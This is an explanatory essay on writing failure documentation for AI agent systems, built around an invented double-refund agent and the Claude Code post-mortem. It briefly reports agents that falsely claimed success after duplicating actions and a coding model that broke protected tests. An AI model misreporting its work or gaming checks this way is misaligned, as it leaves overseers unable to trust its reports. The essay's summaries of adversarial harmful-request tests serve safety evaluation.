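# Writing failure documentation for AI agent systems made of models, tools, memory and orchestration

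## What an agent system is and which documents describe its failures

An AI agent system is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading records, changing files, sending messages and spending money. The model produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions, feeds the results back and calls the model again until the task ends or something stops the process. Failure documentation describes how such a system fails or could fail, under which conditions, how often and with what harm, and what its operators have done about it. Most types of document used for this predate agents. Engineers and researchers designed them for trained models, aircraft or power plants, and each only partly fits an agent system.

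The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of 67 such systems, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) decline to define it and instead look for four properties, each a matter of degree: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, behaves as if it pursued an objective, and plans over many steps. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a shorter working definition of an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The shorter definition is more useful for documenting failures because it specifies the loop.

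### Model, harness and environment

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a safety benchmark for office agents, write an agent system as

$$S = (M, H, E)$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness and $E$ the environment. The model is the learned component. It takes in text and returns text, which may include a request for an action. The harness is the control software around the model: it builds the prompts, defines which tools exist and who may use them, runs the tools, keeps the logs and manages memory. Many authors call it the "scaffold". The environment is whatever the actions change, such as a file system, a database or a customer's bank balance.

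Each turn of the loop starts with the environment in some state $s_t$. The harness builds an observation $o_t$ from that state and the history so far, and passes it to the model. The model returns text and perhaps an action request $a_t$. The harness checks any request against its rules and executes it if they allow it, which moves the environment to a new state $s_{t+1}$. Because the harness controls what the model can observe and change in the environment, the same model can fail in different ways under different harnesses.

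A tool's description, argument format and permission check belong to $H$, while the service that does the work usually belongs to $E$. For example, a shop's refund tool is a few lines of the shop's own code that call a payment company's servers, and a fault can be in the interface between the two.

Memory is what the system carries from one step or session to the next. Models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses commonly replace a long conversation with a summary and continue from there, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measures one such loss. In its tests, about one of three rules was missing on average after the first summary, and about two after the tenth.

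Orchestration is the part of the harness that decides which model or agent runs next and what it receives. In a common arrangement, a central orchestrator splits a job into sub-tasks and hands them to specialised delegates, which generally do not see the whole task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for organisations that run several agents, and concludes that agents that are each safe on their own can still form an unsafe system. That conclusion applies well beyond this arrangement.

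An agent system's configuration is the exact model version, prompts, tools, permissions, memory settings and orchestration code it uses. A trace is the time-ordered log of one run, including the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results.

### A refund agent that pays twice

In this invented example, an online shop runs its customer service on a worker agent with three tools, which let it read orders, pay refunds of up to 100 euros without approval, and send email. The order records show items and prices but no refunds. When a conversation grows long, the harness replaces it with a summary of the customer's request, the facts established and the actions completed. When a tool times out, an orchestrator restarts the worker with that summary as its memory, so that a stuck call does not leave the customer waiting.

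A customer reports a damaged lamp from an order worth 180 euros, and the worker requests a refund of 60 euros. The payment company pays it, but the reply is lost and the tool times out. The summary omits the attempt because a call without a result doesn't count as a completed action. The orchestrator restarts the worker with a record that the customer is entitled to a refund but no record of a payment, so the worker requests 60 euros again. The refund tool checks that the request is below 100 euros and that the total refunds on the order stay below its price. Both checks pass, and the customer receives a second 60 euros.

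Safety engineers have long known of accidents in which every part did what its specification required. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors on its landing legs were expected to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The software interpreted these signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

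The payment half of the story could happen without AI. Square's *Idempotency*, a help page for developers who use its payment service, describes how a payment succeeds, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and a second request charges the customer again. A sender who sees only a timeout cannot tell whether the payment failed, went through or is still under way. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request and reuses on every retry, so that the service carries out the request at most once. Shopify's *Making idempotency mandatory for inventory adjustments and refund mutations* (2025) announced that the e-commerce company would require protection against duplicates for refunds from version 2026-04 of its programming interface. The invented shop's tool has no such protection.

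In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models. Most episodes included a fault, such as a timeout, in the middle of a task. When the reply was lost but the records could show whether the action had gone through, frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still in flight, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. These rates do not transfer directly to the shop, since a repeated refund had no further effect in the simulated billing service. They do suggest that a strong model would usually avoid the second refund if it could still see its first attempt and had some way to look up payments. The shop's worker has neither, and a better model in the same harness would start from the same incomplete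 summary.

Li also found that agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something, so the worker's closing email to the customer is no evidence that the shop paid only once.

### Failure mode, hazard, incident and near miss

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which the system does something it should not, or fails to do something it should. For example, when the reply confirming a refund is lost and the summary omits the attempt, the restarted worker issues the refund again. Stating these conditions lets another engineer reproduce the failure. Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is the mechanism, from a risk, which also includes the failure's probability and the severity of its consequences.

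Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A loss is anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, including lost money or a damaged reputation. In the shop, the hazard is that the system treats a refund as unpaid after the customer has received it. No money has been lost at that point, and none will be if nobody asks for the refund again. Distinguishing hazards from losses helps engineers focus on what they can control. In Leveson and Thomas's example, a nuclear plant's engineers cannot control the wind or the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. Similarly, the shop can control what its system records, but not whether a customer returns extra money.

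An incident is an event in which the system caused harm, so there is an incident once the second 60 euros has been paid. Perset and Aranda (2024) count financial harm as harm to property in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and their definition of an AI incident sets no minimum amount. They classify grave cases separately as serious incidents and note that many small incidents can add up to a serious one.

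A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the worker sends the second request, and an employee who happens to be watching the queue cancels it before any money moves. The system behaved just as badly as in the incident, and only the employee's action prevented the harm.

The OECD uses "hazard" differently from safety engineers, so anyone comparing records from the two traditions has to translate the term. Perset and Aranda define an "AI hazard" as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident, and they include near misses. The cancelled refund would therefore be a hazard in an OECD report, while a safety engineer would call it a near miss and reserve "hazard" for the state that made it possible.

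A contributing factor is a condition that made the failure more likely or more harmful. The double refund has several, including the lost reply, the summary, the restart and the tool that accepts repeat requests. An account that names only one of them as "the cause" will probably lead to one repair when the shop needs two or three.

### Four kinds of document

**Model cards** complement the slightly earlier datasheet, which describes the data used to train and test a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one- to two-page records that accompany a trained model and give its intended uses, test results and limits. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google, responded to biased systems whose errors came to light only after release. It cites the case of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student whose face commercial recognition systems failed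 to detect. Its two sample cards describe a smile detector and a toxic-comment classifier, which return scores but take no actions. Developers of large models now also publish system cards, which are longer reports on the tests, risks and safeguards of a released model or product.

**Hazard analysis** is a structured search, before any harm occurs, for the ways a system could cause it. Older methods such as fault tree analysis break the system into components or chains of events, estimate how each could fail and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that these methods suit electromechanical equipment but miss accidents like the Mars lander's. They propose STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for unsafe commands between parts as well as broken parts. They report that in every comparison so far, STPA has found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost.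 However, they are proponents of the method, and they cite workshop presentations for the details.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice came to AI from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator has to persuade a regulator that an installation is safe enough to run. For the refund agent, the claim might be that double payments will stay below some monthly sum. In a safety case, unlike in a card or a list of hazards, the author commits to a conclusion, which a reader can reject.

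**Incident databases** collect records of harm that has already happened. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) presented the AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation's shared records of failures. McGregor argued that without such records, companies repeat each other's mistakes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names this database and AIAAIC as the two that have gained prominence. Both draw mainly on news and trade media, which are unlikely to report a shop's loss of 60 euros, so failures like the refund agent's are likely to be missing from them.

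Developers publish little of this documentation for agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. It found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30. The index relies on public material and correspondence with developers, so companies may well have internal records that it could not count.

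### The readers and their questions

People in different roles have different questions about the same double refund. An on-call engineer, who responds when the system misbehaves, sees two identical payments and wants to know whether this has happened before and what to switch off. Turning off the refund tool would stop the loss but also block all legitimate refunds, when turning off the automatic restart might be enough. The engineer has only minutes to act and needs a short entry that can be found by its symptom.

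A deployer is an organisation deciding whether to adopt the system. It needs to know whether the failure would occur in its own setting, with its own tools and spending limits, and whether the rate would be acceptable. This failure mode may pose little risk to a second shop whose payment service requires idempotency keys, provided the restarted worker reuses the first key. The documentation should include enough detail for the shop to determine this.

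Auditors and regulators start from someone else's claim that the system is safe enough. They ask what evidence supports the claim, and whether that evidence concerns the configuration now running or one the developer has since replaced.

An outside investigator arrives after the harm and asks what happened, in what order, and which parts contributed. Mitchell and colleagues list the readers of a model card, including developers, policymakers and people affected by the model who may seek a remedy. Casper and colleagues name users, developers, auditors, policymakers and the public. Neither list includes the on-call engineer or the investigator, who both read the documents because something has gone wrong. The investigator is in a weaker position than the engineer, with no access to the harness and no trace of the run unless the operator kept one and agrees to share it.

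## Why a model's test results do not settle how the system fails

The refund example assumes that the shop's system causes the double payment, and that a better model in the same harness would therefore still pay twice. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. If the failure rate barely changes, a deployer can learn most of what matters from the developer's published results for the model, but if it changes a lot, those results describe a system the deployer isn't running. Several groups made this comparison in 2026, and a series of changes to Anthropic's coding product amounted to an unplanned version of it.

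### Six models with and without a harness

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. The benchmarks covered social bias, belief in common falsehoods, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy, which here means siding with an opinion because the user holds it. Each model answered the same questions through a direct call, with only an instruction prompt around it, and inside three simple harnesses:

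- **ReAct** lets the model reason, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question.
- **Multi-agent** adds a second copy of the model that criticises the draft answer, after which the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce** has the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, the workers, answer one each, and a final call, the reducer, combines their answers.

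Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent harness and 68.6% with map-reduce. Compared with direct calls, the map-reduce drop of 7.3 percentage points means about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two drops are within the 2-point margin Gringras set in advance as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

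These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Change under map-reduce | Sycophancy resisted, direct call | Sycophancy resisted, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
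| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no data | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

When the same sycophancy questions were run through a map-reduce system instead of directly, Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, while the average over the five models moved by 0.4. Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to about 2, so a deployer who chose Opus for its resistance to sycophancy in the direct results would have lost most of that advantage in a map-reduce product.

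The multi-agent harness's average is just as uninformative, because it combines a gain of 4.1 points on the test of common falsehoods with a loss of about 7.6 on the test of social bias. Most of that loss came from questions whose answer was in the passage, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

### How the answer options went missing

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. In map-reduce, the splitting step reads the whole question and writes sub-questions in its own words, and each worker sees only its own sub-question. Gringras recorded the input to every call in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were therefore answering an open question, and the reducer, which still had the original question and its options,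 had to use their answers to choose one. The refund agent's summary fails similarly, because it is sensible but omits the one detail a later step needs.

To measure the effect of the missing options, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers when called directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored, which recovers 91% of the loss. Recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The missing options probably explain much of the loss for some models, but the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the effect of restoring them can't be fully separated from the effect of that instruction.

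The format of a question often mattered more than the harness. In another experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. They resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open ones. Open form also raised scores by about 5 points on bias and 6 on falsehoods, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9 points. Scoring may explain part of these gaps, because software checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while another model judged the open ones. A safety score therefore depends on the question format and the scoring method, and agents mostly work in open text.

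A harness that passes the question on intact changes little of the model's input, which helps explain why ReAct had small average effects. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with usable logs contained any tool call, so most of those runs were close to calling the model directly. The tested harnesses were also much simpler than commercial ones, and the tests involved giving answers, whereas a refund agent takes actions. The small average effects are therefore weak evidence about agents that use tools to carry out tasks.

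### The same models inside science agents

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to four GPT models, both on their own and inside each of five harnesses that other researchers had built for scientific work. They counted a request as a failure if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer. With plainly worded requests, GPT-5.2 on its own failed on one of the 50 (2%). Inside the five harnesses, the same model failed on 2%, 4%, 20%, 24% and 72%.

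The newest model in the study, GPT-6-Luna, looked much more robust. It failed on 4% of the plain requests without a harness, and none of the five harnesses raised that rate. On the study's adversarial test, however, its failure rate rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% with one. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. GPT-5.2 already failed on 56% without a harness, and its rate with one ranged from 36% to 76%, so one harness made it considerably safer.

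Greater capability alone does not explain why a harness makes a model more dangerous. On a test of graduate-level science questions, bare GPT-5.2 scored 62%. The harness that raised this score most, to 76%, left compliance with plain harmful requests unchanged, while the harness with the 72% failure rate cut the score to 28%. The cause of the changes is unknown. Switching off tools or memory in two of the harnesses left most of the adversarial increase in place.

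The study used 50 requests, so each one accounts for 2 percentage points and small differences are not meaningful. Copies of GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether the answers would have worked. The increase from 2% to 72% is too large for either problem to explain, though the exact figure may be off.

Tests of general-purpose agents support the same conclusion. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran GLM-5.2 in three harnesses on the same security tests and recorded unsafe outcomes in 54.7%, 12.6% and 23.8% of runs. GLM-5.2 was safer than another model, MiniMax M3, in one harness and less safe in the other two. The benchmark has no run without a harness, so its results don't show whether the safest harness reduced GLM-5.2's unsafe outcomes or the least safe one increased them. For coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that the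 choice of harness made more difference to the safety of stronger models, while weaker ones were vulnerable in every harness. If that pattern holds, model-level results will become a poorer guide to a system's safety as models improve.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's post-mortem of April 23, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

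| In force | Intended change | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found the product less intelligent and preferred to wait |
| March 26 to April 10 | Clear old reasoning once, when a user returns to a session after more than an hour | A bug cleared it again on every later turn |
| April 16 to April 20 | Add a prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 | Coding quality fell |

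The second change most resembles the refund agent's problem. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for its edits and tool calls are available on later turns. A cache, which temporarily stores text the service has already processed, makes follow-up requests cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached text has expired and the service has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's engineers decided to drop old reasoning at that point to make the first request after the break smaller.

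The code was meant to discard old reasoning once after a long pause. Instead, every later request made the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic places the bug at the intersection of Claude Code's context management, the API and extended thinking, the feature that lets the model reason before it answers. Testing the model through the API would not have found the bug, because the faulty instruction came from Claude Code.

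The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments obscured it. One, an internal experiment on how the system queued messages, made the bug hard to reproduce. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when testing the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The wider investigation took longer, partly because the three changes affected different users at different times, and the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

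Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results at medium effort, the first of the three changes, but the company judged the shorter waits to be worth it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right to list all three as problems that internal testing failed to catch. Better tests would not have helped much with the first change, since the mistake was about what users wanted.

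The prompt line went through several weeks of internal testing without any sign of harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The line had shipped on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a user whose code got worse that day could easily have blamed the model. The drop also appeared with the older Opus 4.6, which suggests that the prompt caused it.

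The 3% is the effect of one line on one evaluation, and Anthropic gives no figure for the combined effect of the three changes. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of a security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The two numbers measure different things, and the size of the decline remains unclear.

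The post-mortem is also a company's account of its own mistake. Nolan reports that for weeks beforehand, the company's communications had implied that users were largely to blame. Some customers suspected that the real reason for the changes was a shortage of computing power. Outside evidence gives the technical explanation some support. Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 of the product's session files and found declining reasoning and a shift towards editing code before researching it. InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for the three causes.

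### What model-level results are still good for

Gringras's data also support the view that retesting a model in every harness is a poor use of effort. The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, compared with 1.5% for the model and 15.1% for the benchmark.

Some results on coding agents fit this view. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of coding requests, first with a compact harness called mini-swe-agent and then with three others. Between 67% and 90% of the chains got the same verdict when the harness changed, and no harness raised any model's pass rate. But one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke protected tests in 26% of chains under the compact harness and in 36% to 62% under the others. *BOBA* calls this a property of the model. Since the rate depended so heavily on the harness, it seems better described as a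 property of the model and harness together.

Random variation can also look like a harness effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one harness setting moved a model's score on 15 retail customer-service tasks by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. The noise from running each task once was about 0.133, or two tasks. Anyone who compares two harnesses by running a few tasks once each will find differences that are weak evidence of a harness effect.

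The 0.5% figure is less reassuring than it looks, though, because it describes the same data as the 7.3-point loss. The safe-answer rates for the four arrangements were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, with a mean of about 73.7%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that mean is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194, and the variance between the four rates is about 0.00086. Dividing one by the other gives

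$$\frac{0.00086}{0.194} \approx 0.4\%$$

which is close to the published share. Almost any effect on a yes-or-no outcome looks tiny when measured this way, including one that produces an extra unsafe answer every 14 questions. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others: the models passed about 91% of the bias questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions when called directly.

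A deployer has usually already chosen a model and a task, so they need the result for that combination rather than an average over six models and four benchmarks. DeepSeek's scores on common falsehoods differed by 47.5 points between the best and worst arrangements.

Model-level evidence is still a useful start. Of the five models with complete data, Opus scored highest both directly and under map-reduce, though its lead under map-reduce was only about 2 points. How well such rankings carry over to another harness depends on the task. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), agreement between rankings of the same models in different harnesses ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and both estimates were quite uncertain. The paper recommends testing several harnesses to judge a model, and treating model and harness as one unit to judge a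 product.

Lee and colleagues also call a good result for the bare model a useful starting point, but not evidence that the behaviour will persist in a harness. In their adversarial test, poor bare-model results predicted behaviour in a harness better than good ones did. The model that failed on 56% of requests when bare still failed on at least 36% in every harness, while a bare failure rate of 2% was almost no help in predicting the rate in a harness. Deployers therefore have reason to worry about a poor model-level result, and reason to test the whole system after a good one.

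### Recording the configuration and a baseline

A document that reports a failure rate needs to describe the configuration that produced it, in enough detail for a reader to tell whether it matches the system now running. The model's name isn't enough, because Opus 4.6 kept its name throughout the Claude Code episode while its default effort, memory and prompt all changed. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that the company had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one. Lee and colleagues advise repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. By that standard, test results for Claude Code from March 3 were out of date by March 4.

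The record also has to cover the software that ran the test. When Gringras tested three commercial agent frameworks, the test software left the answer options out of the prompt for the bias questions, so no model ever chose "unknown". This looked like a dramatic increase in bias until Gringras read the exact text that the models had received and found the error.

A configuration shows what the tester ran, but not whether the harness made things better or worse. For that, the tester needs a bare-model baseline: the same model on the same tasks, with the same scoring but without the harness. The effect of adding the harness is then

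$$\Delta = r_{\text{system}} - r_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $r$ is the failure rate. The document should give both rates as well as the difference. In one harness, GPT-5.2 failed on 58% of requests in Lee and colleagues' adversarial test, only 2 points more than the bare model. A reader who saw just the 2 points might take a very unsafe system for a safe one.

A bare model can't take actions such as paying a refund, so it can't be tested alone on tasks that require them. The nearest substitute is to run it in the simplest harness that can do the job, as the coding comparison does with mini-swe-agent. For the refund agent, this could be a plain loop with the same model, tools and spending limit, but without summaries or automatic restarts.

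Suppose the shop stages 200 conversations in which the reply to the first refund gets lost (all of these figures are invented). The plain loop pays twice in 20 of them (10%) and the full system in 90 (45%). The harness therefore adds 35 percentage points, and the shop should examine its summaries and restarts before it pays for a better model. Experiments that isolate a cause can then separate the effect of the summaries from that of the restarts. If both arrangements had failed at 45%, the shop would have to examine what they share, including the model and the refund tool. That tool accepts repeated requests in both arrangements, so its contribution does not show up in the difference between their failure rates.

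## Describing the system that was tested

A shop that builds an agent on another company's model can start from that company's own description of it, which is usually a model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for such a card:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses the model is not for |
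| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may affect the results |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, how the developer estimated variation |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and their preparation |
| Training data | The same for the training data, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
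| Ethical considerations | Ethical questions that arose during development |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know |

The version is the detail in a model card that matters most for failure records. Mitchell and colleagues include it partly so that readers can link known bugs to the right version of the model. The factors section comes closest to covering an agent system, because it describes conditions that affect the results, and a harness is one of these. Mitchell and colleagues encourage developers to adapt the sections, so a developer could report results for each harness there, but the card has no obvious place for tools, memory and permissions.

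### How developers fill in model cards

Known failures belong under caveats, or under "Limitations" in the version of the card common on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards that were on the site in October 2022. Only 17.4% had a limitations section and 15.4% had an evaluation section, while 74.3% had a training section. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

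Even a completed limitations section may contain little about failures. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic and found that only 27.2% of these sections described a limitation of the model itself, or about one card in 20 overall. Among the top 100, 89.2% of the sections included a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production. Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but readers can't use them to predict failures.

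More recent figures are no better, though the samples and methods differ too much to establish a trend from 2022. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool to extract documentation from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. It found no statement of intended use for any model, but it probably fails to extract these statements, since Liang and colleagues had analysed the text of many of them.

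Nearly all of the 97,940 records had a description, but only 211 had one that went beyond placeholder text. Studies of smaller samples found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that 100 Hugging Face cards often mentioned limitations and safety evaluation but rarely described them in depth. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn largely from ethics guidelines. All ten covered the quality of the data, process or results, but they rarely mentioned security measures.

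Writing time is probably not the main obstacle. A Hugging Face employee who wrote 42 detailed cards for Liang and colleagues' study needed about 40 minutes for each. In a test reported in *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), 12 practitioners took an average of 28 minutes to complete an extended card. Hugging Face's user research found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write, which makes sense because a developer who hasn't looked for failures has nothing specific to put there.

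Language models can draft the cards, but they can't make up for missing tests. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write cards from research papers and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. For failure documentation, an empty field is better than a plausible invention, because the reader can see that something is missing.

There is little evidence that better cards change what readers do. Liang and colleagues added their 42 cards to popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, but the other batch of 26 did no better than a control group. Downloads are also a poor measure because a good limitations section should sometimes persuade a reader not to use the model.

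### What a system card adds

A system card may describe a whole product or only the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents in their index: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These are also the four agents for which they found safety evaluations. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card.

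The index entry for Claude Code suggests a reason for the two counts. For the risks evaluated and the internal safety results, it cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. For outside testing, it cites a tool-use benchmark in the same card. But Claude Code's users could choose any Claude model, and the default depended on their subscription, so tests with Opus 4.5 covered only part of what people were running. Even so, Claude Code was the best-documented agent in the index and the only one with information in all eight safety fields.

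ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user through a virtual browser, has its own card. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's tests cover compliance with its usage policies, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the safeguards), hallucinations, fairness, cyber capabilities, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This improves on a card for the model alone, but most of these categories concern misuse and dangerous capabilities. A deployer worried about duplicate orders needs to know how often the whole product makes that mistake after a page fails to load. The product requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, so the deployer would also need to know how often users notice the duplicate and refuse it.

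Most developers in the index disclose much less. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They recorded 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and found no public information for 227 (17%). The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 instead, but the paper and the project's website both give 227, which is the figure to use. The press release also reports the most gaps in safety fields for browser agents (64%), whereas the paper reports the most for business agents (66%).

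The 45 fields are a better starting point for describing an agent than the nine sections of a model card because they include the actions available to the agent, its memory, the steps that need approval, and the ways to stop it. But they are meant for comparing products, and a completed field averages only 14 words. Claude Code's model field begins "Any Claude model", and its memory field is "Hierarchical markdown memory", which is too little detail to rebuild a test. There is no separate field for prompt versions or for the rules on retries and restarts, which matter most in the refund example.

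### A configuration record for the refund agent

The shop needs a record of the exact system behind each test result. For its invented test of 200 staged conversations, the record could look like this (all of the details are invented):

| Part | Setting during the test | Version | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's "standard" model, medium reasoning effort | Exact version unknown; used 9–11 November 2026 | Model company |
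| Prompts | Instructions for the worker and for writing summaries | Worker 14, summary 6 | Shop |
| Tools and permissions | Read orders; refund up to 100 euros per request; send email | Tool code 3.2 | Shop |
| Memory | Summarise after 40 messages; keep the request, facts and completed actions; omit calls without a result | Harness 8.1 | Shop |
| Orchestration | If a tool gives no reply for 20 seconds, restart the worker with the summary, at most twice | Harness 8.1 | Shop |
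| Human approval | Refunds above 100 euros; no extra check for repeated refunds | Approval rules 5 | Shop |
| Outside services | Payment company's test server, with the first reply blocked; no idempotency key sent | Interface 7; server version unknown | Payment company |

A typical product description would say, accurately, that the agent summarises long conversations, but would leave out the rule about calls without a result. A list of features would also leave out the missing idempotency key and the missing check on repeated refunds, so the record should state which safeguards are absent as well as which are present.

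The table is an index to the full prompts, tool definitions and code, which the shop should keep under version control so that an engineer can retrieve the exact text of worker prompt 14. The shop should also record settings that nobody chose, such as a default timeout, because a supplier can change a default without changing anything the shop wrote.

Ideally the harness writes the record automatically at the start of every run. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in under seven weeks, and a document that someone updates by hand each quarter would probably have included none of them. An automatic record also links each trace to a configuration, and an investigator will need that link if the system pays a real customer twice.

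The outside-services row shows that the shop used the payment company's test server. The real server may behave differently. If it rejects a second identical refund within a minute, for example, the test overstates the risk. A reader can only consider that possibility if the record identifies which parts were real and which were substitutes.

### Parts that belong to other companies

It is better to describe every part that can change the outcome, and to record separately who can change that part, than to describe only what the shop controls. The narrower description would leave out both the model and the payment service, and the double refund depends on how the payment service behaves. The shop can't describe the payment service's code, but it can describe what its own tool sends, which replies the tool accepts, how long it waits, and what the payment company promises about repeated requests.

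Staufer and colleagues show how divided control of an agent can be. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent. By contrast, HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build agents from templates on its Breeze platform, which automatically selects OpenAI models. The customer decides what the agent does and whether its actions need approval, but can't inspect the model's behaviour, and HubSpot can't anticipate every use. None of these companies has much control over external tools. A complete description of a Breeze agent would need contributions from OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer, but none of them has an obvious duty to assemble it.

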